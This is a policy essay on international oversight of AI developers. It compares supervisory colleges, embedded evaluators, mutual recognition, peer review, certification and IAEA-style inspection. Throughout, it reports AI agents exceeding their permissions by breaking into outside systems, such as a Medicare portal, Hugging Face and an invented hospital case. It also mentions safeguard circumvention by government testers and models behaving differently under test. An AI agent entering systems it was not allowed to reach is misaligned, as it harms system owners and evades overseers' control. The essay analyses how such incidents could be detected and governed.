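Supervisory colleges became common after the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis also showed that cooperation is limited because each government protects its own taxpayers when a failure is expensive. On 28 September 2008, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue the bank Fortis together. Five days later, the Dutch government bought the Dutch parts of the bank.

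An AI service that runs on American servers resembles a bank branch because it depends on decisions at the parent company. By analogy, the home state would be mainly responsible for how the developer trains and tests its models, and host states for local use. But the Concordat's duty to warn covers a bank's own foreign offices, while an AI agreement would need to cover anyone a developer's systems affect, since the Medicare portal belonged to neither OpenAI nor a customer.

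### A college for one AI developer

Suppose governments set up a supervisory college for OpenAI. The United States would chair it, probably through the FTC and the government's AI testing centre. The FTC can demand documents but doesn't routinely supervise AI developers, and the testing centre has technical staff but no power over developers. The EU's AI Office, the UK and four or five countries with many users could be permanent members. Other countries would join for incidents that affected them. A larger permanent group would make leaks more likely and calls harder to arrange.

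The members would share a file containing:

- a list of the most capable models in internal use, with the safeguards on each
- the developer's risk assessments and outside test results
- a log of incidents, including the country of each affected system
- requests from members and the home regulator's replies.

The log could be the most useful part. California sued OpenAI in mid-November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit appears to be the first by an American authority over the escapes themselves. With the log, an Australian member of the college could check how many of the 80 incidents involved Australian systems without waiting for the case to reach trial.

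The FTC might be able to share part of the file without a new American law, because a 2006 statute lets it give investigation material to foreign enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. But the FTC could share only what it had collected for its own cases, and the statute will expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

In a joint inspection, American officials would use their own legal powers, and foreign officials would attend as guests. The foreign officials could suggest questions beforehand and write their own conclusions afterwards. They would need the developer's or the home regulator's permission to see anything, but would no longer have to rely on a summary.

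An incident call could work like this:

1. Within 24 hours of recording that an agent has entered an outside system, the developer tells the home regulator and the affected member.
2. Within 72 hours of the same record, the home regulator holds a call with the developer and all affected members.
3. The members agree who will warn the system's owner and what to keep secret until the owner has repaired it.
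4. The developer sends a written update a week later.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Under this procedure, the call would have happened by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

The college would also need a procedure for disagreements. In the EU, members of a bank's college normally have four months to agree on the group's capital requirements. If they fail, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host supervisor decides for its local subsidiary. They can also ask the European Banking Authority to settle the dispute. An AI college with no authority above its members could instead require the home regulator to act on a host's request or give written reasons within 14 days. The host could then restrict sales, using the reasons and the shared file as evidence.

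Joint oversight would partly correct the home state's bias. In the earlier threshold model, with a third of use abroad, a 50% chance that host states would close their markets lowered the home state's threshold from 110 to 95. If shared evidence raised that chance to 80%, the threshold would fall to 86, close to the 80 that a regulator would set if it counted everyone. The host states' opposite bias would do limited damage because none of them could stop work in California.

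An unwilling home state could refuse to join the college, or join and share nothing. The host countries could still form one without it. The AI Office could demand documents under EU law and share them with countries that had signed confidentiality agreements. But nobody in the college could inspect the developer's offices, and each member might assume that another was checking a given risk. The supervisors of the bank BCCI had much the same problem.

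### Testing with the developer's consent

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. No statute gives it power over developers, but some have given it a good deal of access. From May 2025 OpenAI let it test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute could use versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests, and see the reasoning of the systems that monitored the models. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic also let British and American government testers try early versions of its safeguards, and restructured the safeguards because of one attack the testers found.

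In December 2025 the institute published a report based on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. It had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though doing so had become harder. For one kind of biological misuse, experts needed about 10 minutes to get around one unnamed model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Withholding the names probably helps the institute keep developers' cooperation, but it also prevents foreign regulators from using the result against a particular company.

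In 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the European Commission was still negotiating for access. In July the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by its own test agents, so government testers should have the same duty to report incidents as developers.

The institute cannot delay a release, demand training records, or compel a company to show it a model before release. Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public in March 2025, and about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge. Nothing public indicates that the institute had access to the internal OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal. Few countries could require more, since Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally requires developers to have models evaluated.

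The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that autumn it tested models from both companies jointly with the British institute. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That September CAISI published test results for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could test without the company's consent because anyone can download the weights.

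American testing is less voluntary than it looks, because the Commerce Department also controls exports and used that power against Anthropic in June. A developer that refuses CAISI access has to consider what else the department might do. The British institute has no such power. It depends on the United States as well as on developers, because the June directive covered every foreign national, which on its face included British officials.

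Joint testing mainly helps regulators that lack expertise. It can give a reluctant regulator in the developer's home country better evidence, but it does not add an incentive to act. If the home country forbids foreign access, other countries can test little beyond models whose weights are public.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model also come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons to work inside a developer: many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

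METR, the research group that analysed incidents for both companies, had tried something similar before this summer's break-ins, though the exercise evidently did not prevent them. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

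On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but a commercial partnership can also discourage criticism.

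METR is a stronger choice in that respect because it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic, which invited it, can presumably ask it to leave.

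OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are narrower than METR's with Anthropic, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

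| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff only, unless Apollo tells OpenAI first |
| Systems | Roughly the tools Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, but not Slack, the staff messaging service |
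| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm anything learned from staff, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable |

The other assessments at OpenAI are even narrower. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

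Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the few employees involved may speak only to approved colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. All the assessors at least have a chance to find what tests of a finished model would miss.

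On 5 November METR published findings from a separate assessment of Anthropic, begun in August. METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

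METR published these criticisms while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which is good evidence that METR can report unwelcome conclusions. Outsiders can't easily check those conclusions, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. The terms for the embedded team limit redactions more tightly, but some of the same evidence might still be redacted as model architecture.

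Embedded evaluators reduce a developer's control over what outsiders know. They don't depend on the home government's goodwill, and Australian officials can read their reports on the same day as American officials. But a report may appear months after an incident. Developers could let evaluators alert an affected government immediately and give the unredacted report to a college of regulators. Neither company seems to have announced that its evaluators may do this.

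### Relying on another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's tests or approvals as its own. Since July 2019, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug regulators of every EU country have been able to rely on each other's factory inspections, so one inspection can serve both sides.

Suppose eight countries each want to test a new AI model and each test costs $5 million. If they all recognised a single test, the total cost would fall from $40 million to $5 million and the wait before release would be shorter. The developer would also have to give only one team access to its secrets instead of eight.

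But repeated tests can catch faults that one test misses. If each test had an independent 30% chance of finding a dangerous fault, two tests would find it about 51% of the time and eight would find it about 94% of the time. Real tests would overlap, so the gain from eight would be smaller, but two quite different tests might be well worth another $5 million.

The greater danger is that developers would choose the weakest tester. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerous hip implant and found European approval bodies that were prepared to accept it. Manufacturers chose and paid the body that assessed their product, and approval from one body let them sell it throughout the EU. An AI developer might similarly take its model to a country that would test it leniently in the hope of getting a new data centre.

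Letting the home state do all the testing would prevent that choice, but other countries would inherit its bias. Foreign regulators relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and they could rely on a home state's tests of a frontier model in the same way. A safer agreement would require two tests, at least one outside the home state, with the foreign tester chosen by lot. Each country would keep the right to run its own test if it had doubts.

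States would also have to agree on what passing a test means. The World Internet Conference calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Contributors to its report included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as British academics, so the idea has some support in both China and the West. But states would find it much easier to agree on test methods than to accept a rival's results.

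Mutual recognition mainly reduces wasted effort. It would not make a reluctant home state stricter unless the agreement set a minimum standard and other countries were willing to withdraw recognition. It would do very little about internal deployment, because a developer needs nobody's approval to use its own model.

### Reviewing each other's enforcement

Peer review examines the regulator instead of the company. The OECD Working Group on Bribery has used it since 1999 to check that parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention apply their laws. Two member countries lead each examination:

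1. The country under review answers a questionnaire about its laws and cases.
2. The examiners visit for about a week and question prosecutors, judges, companies, journalists and campaigners.
3. The whole group discusses their report and adopts recommendations. The country under review can't block them.
4. The OECD publishes the report, and the country later has to explain what it has done.

The group presses countries that are slow to act with extra reviews, visits to ministers and public statements. After Britain dropped its BAE investigation, the group's examiners returned in 2008. The group criticised Britain's outdated law and warned that foreign partners might need to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed a much stronger Bribery Act in 2010. Britain was already discussing reform, but the pressure probably helped.

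The evidence on enforcement is less encouraging. In 2018 the campaign group Transparency International classed seven countries, with about 27% of world exports, as active enforcers against foreign bribery. By 2022 only the United States and Switzerland remained, with about 12%. Pressure from the United States may also explain some of the earlier progress. The political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found in 2011 that countries were about 20 times as likely to enforce their own bribery laws if the United States had already prosecuted a case involving them.

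Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky found a better result when they surveyed foreign firms in Vietnam with a method that concealed individual answers. Bribery fell among firms from countries in the convention after the group began its tougher third round of reviews in 2010, but not among other foreign firms. Britain's new law and heavy American enforcement came at about the same time, so the decline can't all be credited to peer review.

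AI reviewers would need better measures than the number of fines, which can rise because developers behave worse. They could count the following:

| Measure | What it could show | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a developer's record of an incident to a warning abroad | Whether the home state makes developers warn foreigners | Developers may delay making a record |
| Compulsory steps per serious incident, by victim's location | Whether officials discount harm abroad | Incidents differ in severity |
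| Incidents first found by outsiders | Whether reporting works | Nobody counts what nobody finds |
| Days taken to answer foreign regulators | Whether the home state cooperates | A quick answer can be empty |
| A random sample of closed or rejected cases | Why officials did not act | Governments may withhold files |

The last measure would come closest to detecting under-enforcement, because the cases that officials drop rarely appear in public statistics. Examiners could read the reasons given in a sample of files and check whether lost exports played any part.

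Comparing how officials respond to incidents with victims at home and abroad would take several years. Suppose officials took a compulsory step after six of ten incidents with victims at home and two of ten with victims abroad. Even if they treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Reviewers would need more cases, or close comparisons between similar ones.

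Peer review addresses the home state's bias directly and requires less than a foreign inspection of developers. The United States might accept it more readily than other forms of oversight, since Michael Kratsios has endorsed sharing best practices. China seems less likely to agree, since it would have to let foreign examiners question its officials. Countries might also review each other leniently in the hope of receiving the same treatment, so each team should include at least one host state with no frontier developer.

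A government that cares little about criticism can ignore the report. The bribery group had no way to stop Trump's pause in American enforcement in 2025, although the United States had pushed for the convention. If a home state refused a review of its AI enforcement, outsiders could still publish one using court records, company disclosures and foreign regulators' evidence. Transparency International compiles its bribery ratings in a similar way, without needing government permission.

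## An international body that certifies or inspects

Peer reviewers can criticise a government that ignores foreign victims, but they can't penalise it. An international body might be able to, if its members agreed in advance to restrict trade with countries that failed its checks. The body could examine how a government regulates its developers, or inspect the developers directly.

### Certifying a country

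In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification. An international AI organisation would decide whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met a common standard, and national regulators would go on supervising the companies. In outline:

1. Member states agree on minimum rules for developers, which could cover licences, safety tests and incident reports.
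2. Each state puts the rules into its own law and enforces them.
3. The organisation's auditors examine the law and how the regulator applies it.
4. A country that passes gets a certificate. One that fails has to fix the problems first.
5. Members ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

Members might have to apply these bans to keep their own certificates. If Japan kept buying from an uncertified country, it would risk its own exports. This would make a host state less tempted to keep its market open while the others close theirs.

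The import ban is hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to write its software. Blocking access to the model, or refusing to buy it for government use, would be much easier to enforce but would cost the uncertified country less.

Governments could take a long time to agree on the standard. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, says they differ sharply over which AI risks matter, and that the main divide is between developed and developing countries. Governments could start with rules that are useful whatever the risk, such as a duty to warn foreign victims.

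The auditors would also have to examine how governments use their AI laws. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, China has been more aggressive than the United States in adopting such laws. If auditors only counted laws, China would probably score higher, even if its officials rarely used them to protect anyone abroad.

### Aviation audits

The closest working example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. National regulators implement and enforce its standards, which fill 19 technical annexes, as [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited the regulators.

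In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a red flag against the country. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, downgraded Thailand in December, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

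ICAO only issued the finding, and other countries imposed the penalty. Thailand had a strong reason to respond because it depends heavily on tourism. A country with less to lose might have taken longer.

ICAO has also audited the United States, which scored about 90% in 2007. The score gave little indication of how the FAA would later supervise Boeing's 737 MAX. An audit can establish that a regulator has enough staff and legal power without showing how it will treat its largest manufacturer in a crisis.

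Aviation has another advantage that AI lacks. An airline needs permission to land in Tokyo, so Japan can respond to a bad audit by withholding that permission. A developer in San Francisco doesn't need Japan's permission to test an agent, even if the agent ends up on a Japanese computer.

[Re]Group Playbook suggests copying a compromise from the founding of ICAO. At the Chicago conference in 1944, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, while the United States wanted open competition. The delegates left market access to separate deals between countries and agreed on technical matters such as weather reports and pilots' licences. An "ICAO for AI" would likewise handle safety standards and leave export controls and access to computing power to smaller groups.

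More governments would probably join a body like that, but it would have no trade penalty of its own, and Trager and colleagues' scheme relies on one. The Thai case suggests a middle course, in which the body publishes its findings and each country decides what to do about them.

### Money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members examine one another, and it publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix their weaknesses. FATF asks other governments to require extra checks on business with countries on the blacklist and, in the worst cases, to restrict that business.

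FATF's earlier blacklist named 15 countries and territories in June 2000 and eight more in 2001. All 23 had changed enough to come off it by October 2006. Russia, the largest of them, passed a law against money laundering in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003.

Later research also suggests that listing works. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, partly because banks and investors treated the list as a warning. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The estimate is uncertain because countries on the list tend to have other problems, but even half that loss would be serious.

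FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that enforcement lagged well behind. Under AI certification, a home state could likewise pass every law the standard requires and still decline to act against its own developer.

FATF's treatment of the United States is the closest test of what happens when an international body finds fault with a powerful country. In 2016 its examiners gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country did well enough on other standards to stay off the grey list. Congress passed a company ownership law in January 2021, after years of pressure from American police and campaigners as well as FATF. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against domestic companies. FATF may have helped get the law passed, but it couldn't make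 the Treasury keep enforcing it.

### An agency backed by advanced chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a different incentive. Countries would need certification to import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency would write the standards and check compliance. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would require the countries that make the chips to sell only to certified countries.

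Belfield contrasts this agency, which would monitor companies and their data centres, with Trager and colleagues' organisation, which would certify countries. The two overlap, because Belfield's agency would also judge whether a country's regulation was good enough.

The main measurement would be the amount of computing that goes into training a model. Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above which a developer would have to:

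- tell its government before training begins, and later perhaps get approval
- describe how it protects the model from theft
- report how it uses its largest data centres
- submit the model to independent safety tests.

The agency would check that governments applied these rules. It could begin by comparing published documents, then monitor data centres remotely, and eventually send auditors. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA, the nuclear agency the proposal is modelled on, didn't settle its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after it opened.

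Governments would track the chips by giving each one an identity number and recording every sale. Belfield thinks random audits would catch most smuggling because a large training run needs so many chips. Suppose a registry lists a million chips and a company has secretly moved 10,000 of them. Inspectors who checked on 300 of the listed chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

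An auditor could also help confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Belfield says a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to reply, but light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay would be tens of milliseconds. That makes diversion over that distance easier to detect than Belfield suggests.

An uncertified country would keep the chips it had but couldn't buy large numbers of new ones. It would fall behind within a few years, because each generation is much better than the last. It could regain access by meeting the standard. The ban would affect few other buyers. Belfield and co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips were of this kind.

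Belfield expected the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China, and thought China might win relief from US export controls through certification. China may now have less reason to accept outside checks, because it may be able to get good chips by negotiating with Washington. Fudan University describes the controls as moving in 2026 from a blanket restriction towards selective approval, and cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips.

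### Penalties for a home state that controls the chips

A chip ban would put pressure on countries that import their chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield expects might resent the limits. It would put very little pressure on the United States, where most of the leading chip designers and frontier developers are based. American companies do depend on factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines. But Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence, and US export rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology. The two governments are unlikely to cut off American developers because a regulator in Washington closed a case too soon.

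Other penalties are possible, but each has a weakness.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the country's AI services | Host states together | Hurts their own users and invites retaliation |
| No recognition of its safety tests | All members | Costs the developers little unless it delays a release |
| Loss of votes and shared incident reports | The international body | Members lose the country's reports too |
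| End of matching restraint | A rival home state | Makes everyone less safe |

A joint ban could be powerful because it would cover every developer in the country. In the earlier threshold model, a 50% chance of losing one company's foreign earnings of 60 lowered the home government's threshold from 110 to 65. If all the country's developers together earned 300 abroad, a 10% chance of a joint ban would have the same effect. Developers that had done nothing wrong might then press their government to act against the one that had, although they might equally press it to leave the international body.

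Retaliation is the biggest problem. If a country banned American AI, the United States could cut it off with export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes replacing improvised orders like the June one with a permanent US security review agency whose emergency powers are set out in law. The plan includes a path towards mutual recognition with allies. An agency with published powers would be easier to certify, but American officials would still decide whether to use those powers on behalf of foreigners.

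Withdrawing recognition is a weaker but more believable penalty. In the earlier example of eight countries sharing one $5 million test, if the others stopped accepting American results, an American developer would have to pay for up to seven more tests, at a total of up to $35 million per model. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a month's delay to a release would cost it far more.

Benefits can also attract members. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI body could similarly offer models or computing power to poorer countries. These benefits would give the United States little reason to join, because it would supply most of them.

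### Inspection on the nuclear model

Most countries have promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the IAEA checks that they keep this promise.

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. On routine inspections, IAEA staff count and sample the material, and check the seals and cameras they have installed.
3. If the agency isn't satisfied, it can ask for a special inspection, including at places the country hasn't declared.
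4. If the country doesn't cooperate, the agency's board can find that it has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council.

North Korea went through all four steps in about a year. It declared its material in May 1992, and inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the board referred the case to the Security Council in April. The Council only asked the country to reconsider. The inspectors had done their job well, but governments never found a penalty that worked, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

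For AI, a country might declare its largest data centres, its developers' most capable internal models, and every incident in which an agent entered an outside system. Inspectors could compare the declaration with the companies' logs. They would need the backing of national law, as would a treaty on reporting. Sofi (2026) notes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW has 193 member states but can't make a company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review.

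#### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any has been moved, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A similar count would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched.

There is also no agreed amount of computing that makes a model dangerous. Ansari describes how a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in one design might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that does more computing each time someone uses it. The second model would fall well below Belfield's threshold. Developers can also stay under a threshold by building on an existing model. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models in use, and judged none adequate against a highly capable government that was running the model and wanted to evade the controls.

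Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible by arguing that training is physical. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much power as the biggest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 for each item on the main nuclear export list. This is a good argument for inspecting large training runs, but it applies much less to incidents like the Medicare breach, which took a trivial amount of computing. A chip monitor might show that the data centre was busy, but not that an agent had broken into a system.

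Belfield also answers critics who say the IAEA failed, arguing that most assessments credit it with spreading safety standards and detecting violations. North Korea's case supports the claim about detection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's special treatment of the nuclear powers is a more awkward precedent. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that these states offer. If AI oversight copied this system exactly, countries with no frontier developers would be inspected, while the United States and China, the two main homes of frontier developers, could choose what inspectors saw.

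### Checks between the United States and China

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly proposed a scheme for the United States and China in a two-part article in November 2026. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that a deal is possible because mutual restraint is rational for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

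Covering development as well as deployment is a strength, because this year's break-ins happened during tests and training. Whether restraint is rational depends on how much a government expects to gain by cheating. In the earlier example, inspections deterred cheating if they had more than a one-in-three chance of catching it in time. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 5, the chance of catching it would have to exceed three in four. A government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance may value cheating even more highly. The case for a deal therefore depends heavily on how good the verification is.

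*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a 24 November paper by researchers from China and several other countries, addresses that problem. It draws on past cooperation between the United States and China and explains how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that someone can check. For example, "Developers test models safely" is too vague to verify, but an inspector could examine the claim that "No agent in this test could reach the internet".

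Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification. Roughly speaking, oversight-based verification has people examine records and premises, proof-based verification uses mathematical methods to prove something about a computation without revealing its content, and infrastructure-based verification uses equipment in chips or data centres to record how a company uses them. They say these methods vary in maturity. They want the two countries to do research on verification that both can trust, and say that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussions with officials and companies.

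Interviews and log checks could probably start soonest, since they need little new technology. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* says the most straightforward option is to monitor the computing used for training, because data centres are visible and an agreement could require them to produce logs. Chips that prove how a company has used them would be a further step. The article also says real agreements would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

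Its main example is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, since every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

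An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs, which the two governments can see, but leave out internal tests of agents, which they mostly can't. That could still help them manage their rivalry, but it would do little for a country like Australia.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than this. Their new incident channel has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that they negotiated only when and how to announce an earlier understanding on limiting the role of AI. Each side had already decided on restraint for its own reasons.

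Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more ambitious plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. The coalition would track chips to check that nobody exceeded the limits on training. Inspectors would find a large forbidden training run more easily than a small breach of the rules, so a halt may be easier to verify than compliance with rules on how AI is developed, but both countries would have to give up much more.

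### An unreported incident

An invented case shows how certification and inspection would differ in practice. In January a developer in country A tests a new agent, which breaks into a hospital's computer in country C and deletes a week of appointments. The developer records the incident in February but tells nobody. In March an employee reports it to A's regulator, which closes the file in April without penalising the developer or warning C.

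| Stage | Certification | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stays silent | Nobody outside A knows | The next declaration is false, which breaks the agreement |
| The regulator closes the file | Auditors may find the file at the next audit | Inspectors may find the test in the developer's logs |
| C discovers the break-in and complains | The body asks A to explain, or brings the audit forward | The body asks for a special inspection |
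| A refuses to cooperate | A can lose its certificate, and members restrict its AI exports | The board reports A to the members, who decide on a penalty |

Suppose auditors visit every four years and read 40 of the regulator's 200 closed files at random. They would have a one-in-five chance of reading this one, after an average wait of about two years. They could improve the odds by reading every file with a victim abroad. Without the employee's report, the file would not exist, and certification would probably miss the incident unless C complained.

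Inspectors wouldn't depend on the employee or the regulator. Suppose they come every three months and examine a random 5% of the agents' test runs. If the break-in happened in a single run, as the Medicare breach apparently did, they would have a 5% chance of seeing it. If it involved 20 runs, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Software that searched all the logs for connections to outside systems would be much more likely to find the break-in, provided the developer hadn't altered the logs.

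Under either design, someone would have to tell C about the incident. The body's rules should therefore require auditors and inspectors to warn a victim within a day or so of finding an incident, before deciding whether A or the developer broke any rules. The hospital could then look for other damage.

The two designs would also help C in different ways. An auditor's finding would give C a recognised reason to restrict A's AI services and, if A lost its certificate, would oblige other members to restrict them too. An inspector's report could include logs, which would be better evidence if the hospital sued the developer. Neither body could make A's regulator fine anyone. If A were the United States, most of the penalties would have the weaknesses described above.

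### Votes, money, staff and secrets

A home state could use the voting rules to protect itself. FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but as of late 2025 it had not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. At the Security Council, the United States and China can each veto a penalty against themselves. An AI body could let its expert staff make findings that stand unless two thirds of the members vote to overturn them.

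A powerful member can still get around a rule that prevents any one member from vetoing a ruling. The World Trade Organization adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. But the United States stopped the organisation from replacing its appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear an appeal.

Funders can also put pressure on an international body. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its 22% share. An AI body could charge developers instead. Anthropic has committed to spend about $269 billion with three cloud suppliers, so a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $270 million over the life of the contracts. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on inspections. If a treaty set the levy, a developer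 couldn't reduce its payment after a bad report.

The body would have to compete with developers for engineers. Governments might also object to particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. Limiting how many inspectors a country could refuse, and requiring it to give reasons, would help.

Secrecy would hinder even auditors who never entered a company. Under the scheme President Trump set up in June, developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Auditors who don't know the criteria can't tell whether officials followed them. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review and keeping the tests themselves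 secret, as the United States long did with export rules for encryption.

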